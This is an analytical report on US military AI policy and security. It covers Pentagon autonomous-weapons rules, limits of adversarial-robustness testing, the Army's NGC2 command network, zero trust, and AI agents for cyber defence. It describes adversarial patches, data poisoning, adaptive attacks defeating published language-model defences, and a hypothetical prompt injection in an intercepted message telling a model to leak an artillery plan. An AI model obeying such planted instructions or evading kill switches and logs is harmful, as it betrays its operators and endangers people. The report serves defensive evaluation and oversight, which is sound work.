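On 5 June 2026, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders the government to speed up the use of AI in intelligence and war. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. The Just Security article argues for a limited update because the directive's definitions of autonomy are now common reference points in wider debates.

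Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks to American troops, allies and partners if a revision of its autonomous weapons policy sped up fielding or "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the letter as a request to disclose how officials were handling those risks during a rapid rewrite. Faster testing is not always worse, since simulation and automation can run thousands of cases overnight. An adversarial assessment is harder to compress because it needs soldiers, equipment and enough time for the red team to try another approach when one fails.

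Section 1513 of the subcommittee draft for 2027 would require the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including the directive, within a year of enactment. The most important change for security is that the policies would also have to cover AI systems that support or materially influence decisions about the use of force, such as tools that develop targets or recommend attacks. Maven would almost certainly come under the new policy, and the unarmed drone probably would too, since its sightings feed into the choice of targets.

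The 2023 directive already requires weapons to be auditable. Section 1513 would extend "auditability, traceability, and accountability" to the decision tools. If a brigade shelled the wrong vehicles, investigators could try to reconstruct which sightings, messages and model version had led to the recommendation. That would help them tell an ordinary mistake from a prompt injection. The draft leaves the Pentagon to decide what records are "appropriate". Keeping the original inputs would matter a great deal, because a log that contained only the language model's summary would omit whatever an attacker had made the model leave out.

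The subcommittee's summary says the new policies must provide for "rapid revalidation", meaning a quick check that a changed system still works. The bill itself calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities following material changes" to software, models, data or the way a system is used. If a drone's makers retrained its model overnight because the enemy had started painting tanks, revalidation would mean testing the new model quickly before it flew, whereas fielding would only mean putting it into use. Other parts of the section require validation, testing in proportion to risk and periodic review, so the Pentagon could combine them into a sensible fast retest. But it could also write a procedure that measured success mainly by speed, and the text would give Congress little ground to object.

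The draft would formally recognise conditional or temporary use, with measures to reduce the risk. It would also require reports to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032, stating which systems the Pentagon had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. These reports would partly address Human Rights Watch's complaint about the existing review, at least for members of Congress.

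Whether any of this becomes law depends on a negotiation with the Senate. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House committee approved its version on 5 June, the day of the White House memorandum. It is less specific than the Senate bill and defers more to the Pentagon. The elements required by the subcommittee text do not mention cybersecurity or anti-tamper design by name, and the closest is "operational resilience". Other Pentagon instructions would still require both. But a revised directive could include every element on the House list and still drop the rule that three senior officials must check cybersecurity and anti-tamper design before a weapon is fielded.

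## What tests can prove about a model's resistance to attack

A laboratory can certify a lock by attacking it with a fixed list of tools for a fixed number of minutes, and a radio's encryption by checking that the device carries out a published algorithm correctly. Both tests rely on a written definition of correct behaviour. Nobody can write one for the reconnaissance drone's model, because nobody can list which arrangements of pixels are tanks. Testers also cannot try every image. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Testers have to use a sample, and what they can conclude from it depends heavily on who picks the images.

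### What counts as an adversarial input

Let *f* be the model, *x* an image that it classifies correctly, and *ε* a limit that the tester sets in advance. The altered image *x* + *δ* is an adversarial input if

‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* and *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Without the limit, swapping a photograph of a tank for one of a lorry would count as an attack. The tester must also choose how to measure the change. One common measure, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single colour value. Another, ℓ₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few values or a tiny change to many.

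Researchers then run an attack program that searches for changes within the limit, and they report the share of images that the model still gets right. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives such figures for four image classifiers trained to resist these attacks. The strongest got 79.7% of 1,000 ordinary photographs right, but only 62.3% when the attack could change each colour value by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255. The weakest scored 46.5% under one standard attack and 42.2% under another, with the same images and the same limit. Any such score is therefore only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack, because a better attack may lower it.

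*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones to measure how much accuracy models lose on unaltered inputs when they are made resistant to attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the most robust model got 93.6% of unaltered pictures right and 75.3% under attack. The best undefended model got 99.5% of unaltered pictures right, so the robust model made about thirteen times as many mistakes when there was no attack. Some of this gap comes from differences in network design, but defended CIFAR-10 models still lost an average of 7.6 percentage points compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design. A unit that expects little deception might reasonably prefer the undefended model.

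A model that scores well under attack may still classify images differently from a soldier. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. A classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another, which is no better than chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted the same choices about 86% of the time. The researchers designed the images to provoke disagreement, so the result does not measure performance on ordinary photographs, but an enemy would look for images that cause this kind of disagreement.

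### What 300 clean trials support

Suppose the drone's model misidentifies vehicles at some unknown rate *p*. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound, the tester asks how high *p* could be before a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a mistake, the tester can claim only that the error rate is below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. If the drone reports 500 vehicles a day, an error rate just under 1% could still mean nearly five wrong reports a day.

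The trials have to be independent of each other and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred video frames from one flight past one tank are closer to a single trial than to 300, and trials held in summer don't show how the model will perform in snow.

Even with a perfect sample, trials only estimate how often a model fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. An enemy who picks the inputs can make it fail far more often. Suppose a roof marking makes the model call any tank a lorry, but nobody paints it on a tank during the trials. The model can pass 300 trials, or three million, and the correctly calculated upper bound on its failure rate will shrink towards zero, yet it will fail every time once the enemy paints the marking on every tank.

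Trials that include an attack can mislead in the same way. In a road experiment in *AdROD* (2026), a paper on protecting self-driving cars, researchers attached a printed patch to a stop sign and drove a camera towards it. The patch never fooled the undefended detector between 20 and 12 metres away. It succeeded 78% of the time between 12 and 8 metres, every time between 8 and 4 metres, and 46% of the time closer than that. A tester who had stopped at 12 metres would have recorded no successful attacks. The patch's failure at longer range is somewhat reassuring for a drone flying a kilometre up, because the camera has to resolve the pattern for the attack to work, but a tank's roof has room for a much larger patch.

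### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is the most widely used way to get a mathematical guarantee for a large model. Most later work builds on the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The defender makes many copies of the incoming image, adds different random noise to each, runs the ordinary model on every copy, and takes the most common answer. The noise tends to mask a small change by an enemy because it is much larger than the change.

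The guarantee depends on how one-sided the vote is. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let *p*A be the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ₂ size below *R* can alter the outcome of the vote, where

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "tank" and the other 10% as "lorry". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

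The proof uses the worst possible model. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all models that answer "tank" on 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that model, a change of size *d* cuts the share of "tank" votes to Φ(1.28 − *d*/*σ*), where Φ converts a position back to a probability. The share reaches 50% when *d* is 0.64. Any real model that starts with the same 90% share does at least as well. The guarantee therefore covers every change within the radius, even one chosen by an enemy who has the weights, because the only random element is the noise, which the defender draws.

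The defender can only estimate the vote from a sample, so a milder form of the sampling problem remains. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, accepting a 0.1% chance of error. This took 110 seconds per image from the large ImageNet collection. A vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds but gave an answer without a certified radius. They proved the result for classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Engineers would have to adapt it for the drone's detector, which must also find the vehicle.

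#### How small the certified change is

A radius of 0.64 is tiny. An enemy could change one colour value by 163 steps out of 255, a hundred values by 16 steps each, or a thousand by 5 each before reaching the limit. Spread evenly over the whole 224-by-224 image, the change is less than half a step per value. Larger radii are possible, but fewer images qualify for them. The table gives the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, with the radius converted into steps.

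| Certified radius | Equivalent change to 1,000 colour values | Images correct and certified at that radius | Unaltered images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 steps each | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 8 steps each | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 16 steps each | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 24 steps each | 12% | 44% |

The network behind these figures is small by current standards, and a newer one should certify a larger radius, but it would need a much larger one to cover a painted vehicle. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels fills about 5% of the image. If the paint changes each of its 7,500 colour values by 100 steps, the ℓ₂ size of the change is about 34, more than fifty times the radius in the example. The same colour change on a patch of 10 by 10 pixels has a size of about 6.8. The model might still resist either patch, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can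 certify a radius larger than the theorem's from the vote alone, because some model with the same vote would fail just beyond the theorem's radius.

The theorem guarantees a constant answer, which need not be the right one. If poisoned photographs had taught the model that tanks with a roof marking are lorries, it might classify a large majority of the noisy copies as lorries, and the certificate would then guarantee that small changes to the image could not correct the mistake. Protecting against corrupted training labels requires a separate guarantee, such as the one *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives by applying the same idea to the labels. Smoothing also does not stop anyone from copying the model's weights. The guarantee would still hold inside the radius, but a thief could use the copy to search for changes outside it that alter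 the model's answer.

### GARD and SABER

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, tried to get beyond defences that stop only one kind of attack. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) set out to develop a theory of why models can be fooled and defences that would work against broad categories of attack. DARPA's *GARD* lists four products that outside researchers can use:

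- Armory, a virtual platform for repeatable tests of defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models
- APRICOT, a set of photographs of physical patches for testing object detectors
- Google Research's "test dummies", sample defences on which people can practise evaluation

GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. A DARPA official told DefenseScoop (2024) that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of its tools. But "state of the art" compares a defence with other defences, many of which are weak. The test equipment is probably the more lasting contribution. It lets laboratories compare results, which was hard when everyone used their own attacks. However, DARPA (2021) described Armory as a place to pit defences against "known attacks", so its tests may not show how well a defence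 resists new ones.

DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), builds attackers instead of defences. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, and the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The laboratory findings could exaggerate the danger. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly had complete control over the data and access to the model's internal workings. The findings could also understate the danger, because an enemy can combine a painted pattern with jamming and an intrusion.

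In March 2025 the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, told prospective bidders that the Pentagon had no established phases for AI red-teaming to match those for ordinary cyber tests, no testing ground for AI red teams and no proper guidelines for certifying them. The operational test office had made tests of evasion and poisoning compulsory three months earlier, apparently before the Pentagon had a settled way to carry them out.

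SABER's plan has two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone. In each, a red team attacks the system four times with a mixture of physical, electronic, cyber and AI techniques, improving its methods between attacks. An intrusion counts only if it affects the AI, so knocking out the vehicle's radio would not count. The red team's score combines how much of its performance the system keeps under attack with the time and money the attack took. For example, if a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h slows to 8, it has kept 0.4 of its performance.

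The time and cost figures may be the most useful part. Knowing that two people carried out an attack in a week with paint would help an authorising official more than a percentage from a standard image collection. But the programme's numerical targets, such as a score 20% above the starting level by the third experiment, measure whether the red team improves. DARPA could meet them all without making any vehicle safer if the vehicle's makers don't act on what the team finds.

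DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme's exercises to "discriminative AI", meaning models that recognise or classify things, which excludes language models. The exercises will therefore not show whether a planted message can steer the model that writes summaries for the brigade's staff.

No exercise results appear to be public, and the recent news is about contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February. In May, Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the contract runs its full length, work will continue into 2028. BAE's work covers systems that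 the Pentagon could deploy within one to three years, so some may enter service before the final results arrive.

### Whether defences survive attackers who adapt

Testing a defence only against known attacks makes it look stronger than it is. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs an attack to defeat it, as a competent enemy would. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences for language models in this way. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the developers of most of them had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

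*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks defeated two fixed defences, and proposes one that learns from the attacks it meets. That could help, but an enemy could also send messages that teach the defence something false. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that defences meant to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model's training data had looked strong partly because researchers kept testing them with fixed attacks. A contractor that trained a model on secret aerial photographs should not put much trust in results from such tests.

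Some defences hold up in the tests researchers have tried. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence for image models that kept working against two adaptive attacks and outperformed two rival defences. This result is encouraging but provisional, because the defence's developers ran the tests themselves and two adaptive attacks are few. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether language models can break such defences unaided, specialists generally regard these defences as much easier to break than traditional security systems.

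These studies can give attackers more time and access than a real enemy would have. A tank crew cannot query a drone's model thousands of times before driving past it, but an enemy that captures a drone may be able to, so testers should record how much access each attack needed. Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defence truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could overcome it in a day, and most armies could afford such a cluster.

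### What to tell the authorising official

A tester can responsibly report what the team tried, under which conditions, and what happened. For the drone, the report might state that the model identified all the vehicles correctly in 300 separate summer sightings, which supports an error rate below 1% in similar conditions without enemy interference. It might add that a red team with a copy of the weights spent ten days on painted patterns and made the model report a tank as a lorry from 200 metres but not from 800. The result at 200 metres proves that the weakness exists, while the result at 800 metres shows only that this team did not succeed in ten days. The tester should resist requests to turn that failure into a probability.

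The report should also identify the tested model file by its hash and list what the testers did not try, such as snow or decoys that give off heat. If the model has a certified radius, the tester should express it in pixel changes, so that the official does not mistake it for protection against paint. The official can then set conditions that a bare statement that the model is "robust" would not help them set, such as requiring an analyst to confirm any sighting made from below 800 metres.

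Many engineers would say the official should worry less about the model and more about the system around it. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian similarly complains that security work has been "overly focused on the model" and neglects the sensors, data links and surroundings. If the surrounding system can catch a wrong answer, the model doesn't need to resist every attack. Suppose a painted pattern fools the camera model half the time, a decoy heat source fools a thermal sensor half the time, and an analyst misses one in five of the errors that remain. If these failures are independent, 5% of the attacks succeed.

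Assuming that two sensors fail independently can overstate a system's resistance, because an enemy can choose an attack that affects both. A net that hides a tank from a camera, for example, may also hide its heat from a thermal sensor. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of research on self-driving cars, concludes that camera-based and laser-scanner-based systems both remain vulnerable. A second sensor helps most if it works on a different principle and the red team has attacked both together.

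Human checks have better support, since the experiment by Reznik and colleagues suggests that people and models tend to make different mistakes. An analyst who sees the picture may reject the label "lorry" for a vehicle with a gun barrel. But human checks work best against false sightings. When the model misses a tank altogether, the analyst has no report to check. Somebody would have to watch the raw video to notice the tank, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

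Limits on how a system is used are the defence that depends least on the model. The Army could forbid artillery strikes based on a drone's report alone, or program an armed drone never to fire outside a marked area. Such rules mean missing some opportunities to strike, and the area limit protects nobody inside the area. The area limit also requires accurate position data, which jamming can block. But ordinary code can enforce this limit, and a tester can check that code line by line and try every boundary case, much as a laboratory would when testing a radio.

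## Protecting command networks that run AI

A command network is harder to test than a single drone, where a red team can spend ten days on attacks and describe fairly exactly what it tried. A failure in the network also spreads further, because its applications share data. If an enemy forges one report of tanks north of the river, the map shows the tanks, the language model includes them in the brigade's summary, the artillery software proposes a strike, and the supply software sends ammunition. A careful officer who compares the four screens will find that they agree, because all four rely on the same forged report.

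A stolen login also gives an intruder more access on a shared network. A clerk's password on a separate artillery system opens only the artillery software, but on a shared network it opens whatever the access rules allow. How much the intruder can reach therefore depends heavily on whether anyone has written those rules and switched them on.

The chance that a network contains an exploitable flaw also rises with the number of applications it runs. If each application has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an intruder can exploit, the chance that a network of 40 contains at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. At 5% each, it is 87%. These figures assume that flaws occur independently, but applications built on the same software library tend to be vulnerable together. This makes a network with no exploitable flaws somewhat more likely, but it also means that one flaw may give an intruder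 access to several applications at once.

Sharing a network also has a security advantage, because defenders can monitor it from one place and patch each shared component once. A dozen separate systems would each need their own passwords, patches and specialists.

### The Army's new command system

The US Army is replacing separate systems for artillery, supply, airspace and other jobs with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes NGC2's four layers. The transport layer consists of the radios and satellite links that carry information, and the infrastructure layer provides servers and cloud computing. The data layer gives every application a common source of information, partly through machine-learning services. The application layer holds the tools that soldiers use.

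The Army requested about $3.3 billion for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) in fiscal 2026, including $140 million for the data layer. This is the cheapest layer, but an intruder could probably mislead more units from it than from any other. Its small share of the budget doesn't prove neglect, since radios cost more than software.

Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract for a prototype in 2025, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. It built the prototype for the 4th Infantry Division around its own Lattice software, while Lockheed Martin led a parallel version for the 25th. Eight weeks after winning the contract, Anduril said its prototype was working in a battlefield test.

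### The memo of September 2025

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the prototype's authorising official, wrote an internal memo that rated it "very high risk". Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, describes three groups of weaknesses:

- **Access.** Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job.
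- **Logging.** The system kept no record of what users did.
- **Applications.** The platform hosted third-party software that the Army had not assessed. One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

Chiulli thought an enemy was likely enough to gain "persistent undetectable access" to justify the rating. According to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, he also wrote that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

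The weaknesses made each other worse. An intruder with one soldier's account could have read everything, and a flawed application might have let them in without an account. Investigators would have had no log to show whether there had been an intruder or what they took. The vulnerability counts need more caution. Scanners often report duplicates and flaws that no attacker can reach, so 200 findings do not mean there were 200 ways into the system. They do mean that the software needed a lot more checking before anyone could vouch for it.

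The listed weaknesses would have exposed any model on the platform, though none was specific to machine learning. Someone who can open every application may be able to change a model's input data, which is easier than working out how to deceive the model.

### Replies and repairs

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. According to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had switched on existing Lattice features that were not part of the initial prototype. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which may well be true, since the memo's counts concern third-party applications.

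The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said its security process had helped the programme and the vendor sort and reduce the vulnerabilities. The Army also said the repairs let an exercise go ahead "without delay" on 15 September, ten days after the memo, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. On 3 October Garciga told Stone that engineers had fixed many issues within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

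Luckey's explanation is plausible for access and logging, because engineers can switch on existing controls quickly. It doesn't explain why the platform hosted applications that the Army had not assessed. All the evidence for the repairs comes from the people responsible for them. No second assessment from Chiulli's office appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what rating the prototype would have received in October.

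Under Secretary of the Army Mike Obadal objected to the way Chiulli had raised the problem. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," he said, adding that the right people could have settled it in a conversation. A conversation is faster but leaves no record for the next official, the testers or Congress to check. The memo doesn't seem to have slowed the repairs.

The U.S. Army has since asked for more documentation, at least from larger programmes. In a policy memorandum of 12 December 2025, *Enhancing Cybersecurity Strategies Reviews for Decisive Overmatch*, Garciga wrote that programmes' cybersecurity strategies "often lag" and miss chances to build security in early. If a strategy needs approval from the Army's or the Pentagon's chief information officer, the programme must now get a written security endorsement at least 30 days before events such as a contract award or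 first release.

### Where the programme stands in late 2026

By August 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that they scan every application's code and review its risks before letting it in, continue to scan it in use, and have turned away vendors that could not meet the security requirements. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The Army has not said which application it was or what the investigators found. A year before the test, the NGC2 prototype did not log what its users did.

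The Army also tested the system in a division-scale exercise in May that included cyber and electromagnetic attacks based on real threats. U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes the exercise but doesn't give the results. GAO reports that after an exercise in early 2026, the Army's test command still listed a review of system vulnerabilities as a subject for future tests.

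In late July about 10,000 soldiers used NGC2 in the Mojave Desert. Officials called the event a success, but DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reported overheated equipment and semi-frequent connection failures. The Army then declared the prototyping phase over.

The Army had already chosen Anduril in June to lead a common data layer for both divisions, with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft. Using one data layer lets the Army concentrate its security work, but a flaw in it could affect both divisions and every unit that joins later. Two different versions would probably not have shared all their flaws.

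The Army is now extending the system to more units. In September, Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the corps was getting only the transport and infrastructure layers, while I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, would get all four layers, starting with software in October. In October, Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, with an initial $162.8 million to extend the data layer to I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The same month, nine companies won awards worth $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Each application will need the checks that some of the 2025 applications missed.

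The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the system by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had neither a schedule showing which units would get it in which year nor an estimate of its total lifetime cost. The Pentagon agreed to produce both. Old and new networks will have to exchange data during the changeover, and without a schedule nobody can yet say how long each connection will need protection.

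Congress has used funding to press for better planning. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1509 of the 2026 NDAA limits spending on CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan for joint command, until the Secretary provides a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress. The condition concerns management, and a framework could meet it even if it measured progress only by how many systems the Pentagon had connected. Counting the connections that have passed an adversarial test would be more useful. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the bill would also withhold half of NGC2's development money until the Army reported to Congress, but whether that condition became law is unconfirmed.

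### How zero trust works

A zero trust network checks every request, wherever it comes from, whereas traditional networks check people at the edge and largely trust them once they are inside. When an artillery clerk tries to open an intelligence report on a tablet, for example, the network confirms the clerk's identity and checks that the tablet is registered and has its latest patches. A policy server then compares details about the clerk, such as clearance, unit and job, with the label on the report. A gate in front of the data, called a policy enforcement point, allows or blocks the request, and the network logs the result.

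The Pentagon's Zero Trust Strategy of November 2022 sets out 152 activities. Ninety-one make up the target level, which Pentagon organisations must reach by 30 September 2027, the end of the fiscal year. These include multi-factor login, a device inventory, access rules and central log collection. The other 61 make up the advanced level, which relies more on automation and continuous behaviour analysis and has a later timetable. Separate guidance covers weapon hardware.

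The best-known success is Flank Speed, the Navy's cloud service for email and office work, which met 151 of the 152 activities in a 2024 assessment. But an office system with a steady connection is one of the easier cases, and it is unconfirmed how many battlefield networks are on course for the 2027 deadline.

**Data labels.** To apply access rules, a network must be able to identify each item. Labels are machine-readable tags that record, for example, an item's classification, origin and permitted readers. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* describes the Army's use of attribute-based access control, which compares these labels with facts about the user. This allows finer distinctions than a rule based on job title alone. But people make labels too loose or too strict, and a label that is too strict can keep a warning from the unit that needs it.

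Language models make security labelling harder. A summary drawn from nine unclassified reports and one secret report should normally be labelled secret, because readers may be able to infer the secret report's contents. Software that applies this rule automatically will block many summaries from the junior staff they were meant to help, but without the rule, the model could reveal secrets to people who aren't allowed to read the original report.

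A log records who opened, changed or sent data, and when. Software can compare the log with normal behaviour and raise an alarm if, for instance, an artillery clerk starts downloading personnel files at three in the morning. A network that runs AI also needs to record the model's version, inputs and outputs. Without these records, investigators may know that a staff officer received a false summary but not why.

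The table sets these measures against the weaknesses in Chiulli's memo.

| Weakness in 2025 | Zero trust measure | Likely effect | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any user could open everything | Access rules that compare the user with the data's label | A clerk's stolen account opens only what a clerk needs | A commander's stolen account still opens a great deal |
| No record of users' actions | Central logs and automatic analysis | Investigators can trace a theft, and software may spot it early | An intruder who behaves like the account's owner |
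| Applications the Army had not assessed | Code scans, approval before use and separate network segments | A flawed application stays out or reaches little data | Flaws that scanners miss, including those in a model's weights |

The prototype had problems because its developers built first and left some basic controls until later, not because a policy was missing. The Pentagon had published its strategy almost three years before Chiulli wrote the memo, but a 2027 deadline gave a prototype team in 2025 little immediate reason to add the controls sooner.

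#### Where zero trust falls short

Zero trust checks the identity and permissions of users and devices, but not whether the information they send is correct. If a painted tank fools the reconnaissance drone, the false report still passes every check because it comes from a registered device over an encrypted link. The network can reduce the damage by labelling the sighting as unconfirmed and keeping that label attached when applications copy the report. Staff should also be able to see when three apparent confirmations all come from one drone.

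Constant checking is also difficult at the front. If jamming cuts a unit off from the policy server, the network can refuse its requests or honour recent approvals for a while. Most commanders would prefer the second, but then a captured tablet may keep working for several hours. Local servers can do some of the checking, though they give the enemy more equipment to capture.

Security controls also have to be easy for soldiers to use. Axios reports that an early version of the NGC2 tablet software made troops enter long, complex passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once and further checks run in the background. This probably improved security as well as convenience, because people tend to share devices or leave them unlocked when logging in is difficult.

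### Opening weapon makers' software interfaces

A 2026 Pentagon policy requires weapon makers to open their software interfaces. An interface defines the messages that one program can send to another, such as a request for a drone's position or an order to change its route. If the drone's maker is the only company that knows the message format, the Army has to pay that company each time it wants to connect something new. An open interface lets other companies make those connections.

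The policy suits NGC2, which is meant to combine products from many vendors. Anduril, which profits from supplying the data layer that connects them, argues that no single company should control the Army's whole command system. It says a common data layer lets the Army add sensors, applications and weapons without rebuilding the underlying system each time.

An open message format can help defenders by letting them attach monitoring tools that the weapon's maker does not sell and replace a vulnerable component without waiting for the maker to repair it. It also lets more independent testers examine how a weapon handles malformed or forged messages. Keeping the format secret offers weak protection, since an enemy can steal the documents or study a captured drone.

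Every working connection gives an attacker another way in. If the drone's interface accepts new routes from any application on the network, an intruder who had compromised a weather application could fly the drone to the enemy. The Army can publish an interface without giving everyone permission to use it, and it should treat reading a drone's position very differently from changing its route. Each application needs its own identity and the narrowest permissions that let it work, and the drone should check both before acting on a request. Someone also has to review these permissions when applications change, which will take more staff as the number of vendors grows.

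### Language models and agents on military networks

Commercial AI models are now going onto the Pentagon's classified networks. The Army is also preparing a "model armory" to deliver AI to units in the field, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.

Language models complicate zero trust because they act on behalf of people. A model that searches the network using a brigade commander's permissions can open almost anything. An intercepted message in the search results could contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction to copy the artillery plan into a widely shared folder. If the model complies, the request comes from a valid account on an approved device, so the policy server has no obvious reason to block it.

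A safer design gives the model its own identity, with fewer permissions than the commander's. A separate model that never reads intercepted messages moves the files. These limits make the assistant slower and less useful, so users will press for exceptions. The log should record the model's actions separately from the commander's, or investigators may blame the wrong one.

#### Agents that defend the network

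The Army wants to use AI agents for cyber defence because its sensors produce more data than analysts can follow. In August 2026 it invited companies to help build Project Griffin, a pilot programme whose agents would read the sensor feeds and use the Army's existing tools, such as Microsoft Defender, to respond to attacks. Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed" (Harper, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*).

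A defensive agent is an attractive target because it needs broad powers to do its job. An intruder who controls an agent that can disconnect computers can shut down a headquarters without writing malware. Even without controlling the agent, an intruder may be able to make it cut a brigade off from its own artillery by creating harmless events that look like an attack.

False alarms would cause trouble even if no enemy provoked them. Suppose the sensors record a million events a day, of which ten are hostile. An agent that catches all ten but misjudges one harmless event in a thousand will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 99% of its alarms will be wrong. Analysts could discard the false alarms if they had time, but an agent that disconnected a computer after every alarm would probably do more damage than the intruders.

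The Army's solicitation addresses this with "confidence thresholds", which administrators can adjust to decide how sure the agents must be before they take a given kind of action. A high threshold for disconnecting a command post and a low one for flagging an odd login would be sensible. The system must also include:

- a complete, automatic record of every action
- a master kill switch that stops pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds
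- an undo function that reverses the agents' commands
- a zero trust design, which assumes that an intruder is already inside

A record of the agents' actions, a kill switch and a way to undo commands are good requirements, but each depends on details. The agents should not be able to edit the record, and the kill switch has to work when the network is under attack. Undoing a command that disconnected a unit restores the connection, but does not make up for the fire support the unit missed.

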